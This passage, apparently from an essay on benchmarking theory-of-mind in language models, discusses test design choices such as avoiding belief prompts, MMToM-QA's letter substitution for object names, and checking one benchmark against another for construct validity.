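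This is good evidence that recognising the order isn't what makes those questions hard. It doesn't show how models would do if nobody asked about beliefs. Testing that requires tasks that never mention beliefs, along with some where beliefs don't matter, to catch models that read too much into a situation. Wagner and colleagues recommend interactive settings, where the model has to act. These are harder to build, and failures in them are harder to explain.

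Test designers face a similar choice about whether to keep familiar details. Objects in MMToM-QA are sometimes in strange places, such as a remote control in a fridge, so Kim and colleagues replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters. This prevents a model from relying on where things usually are, but people use that knowledge when they guess what someone is looking for.

Hu and colleagues would design a test according to its purpose. A test of whether a model can reason about beliefs at all should remove every other difficulty. If the model will work with people whom a misunderstanding could harm, the test should include those difficulties, because the model will face them in use.

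One test can't serve both purposes, but a second test can provide a check on the first. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for applying the social sciences' formal measurement models to many benchmarks at once, since several are usually presented as measuring the same ability. A builder could run a controlled set like Priya's alongside an interactive task and see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. This comparison requires results from a good number of models, and models from the same company may be too similar to count as separate cases.
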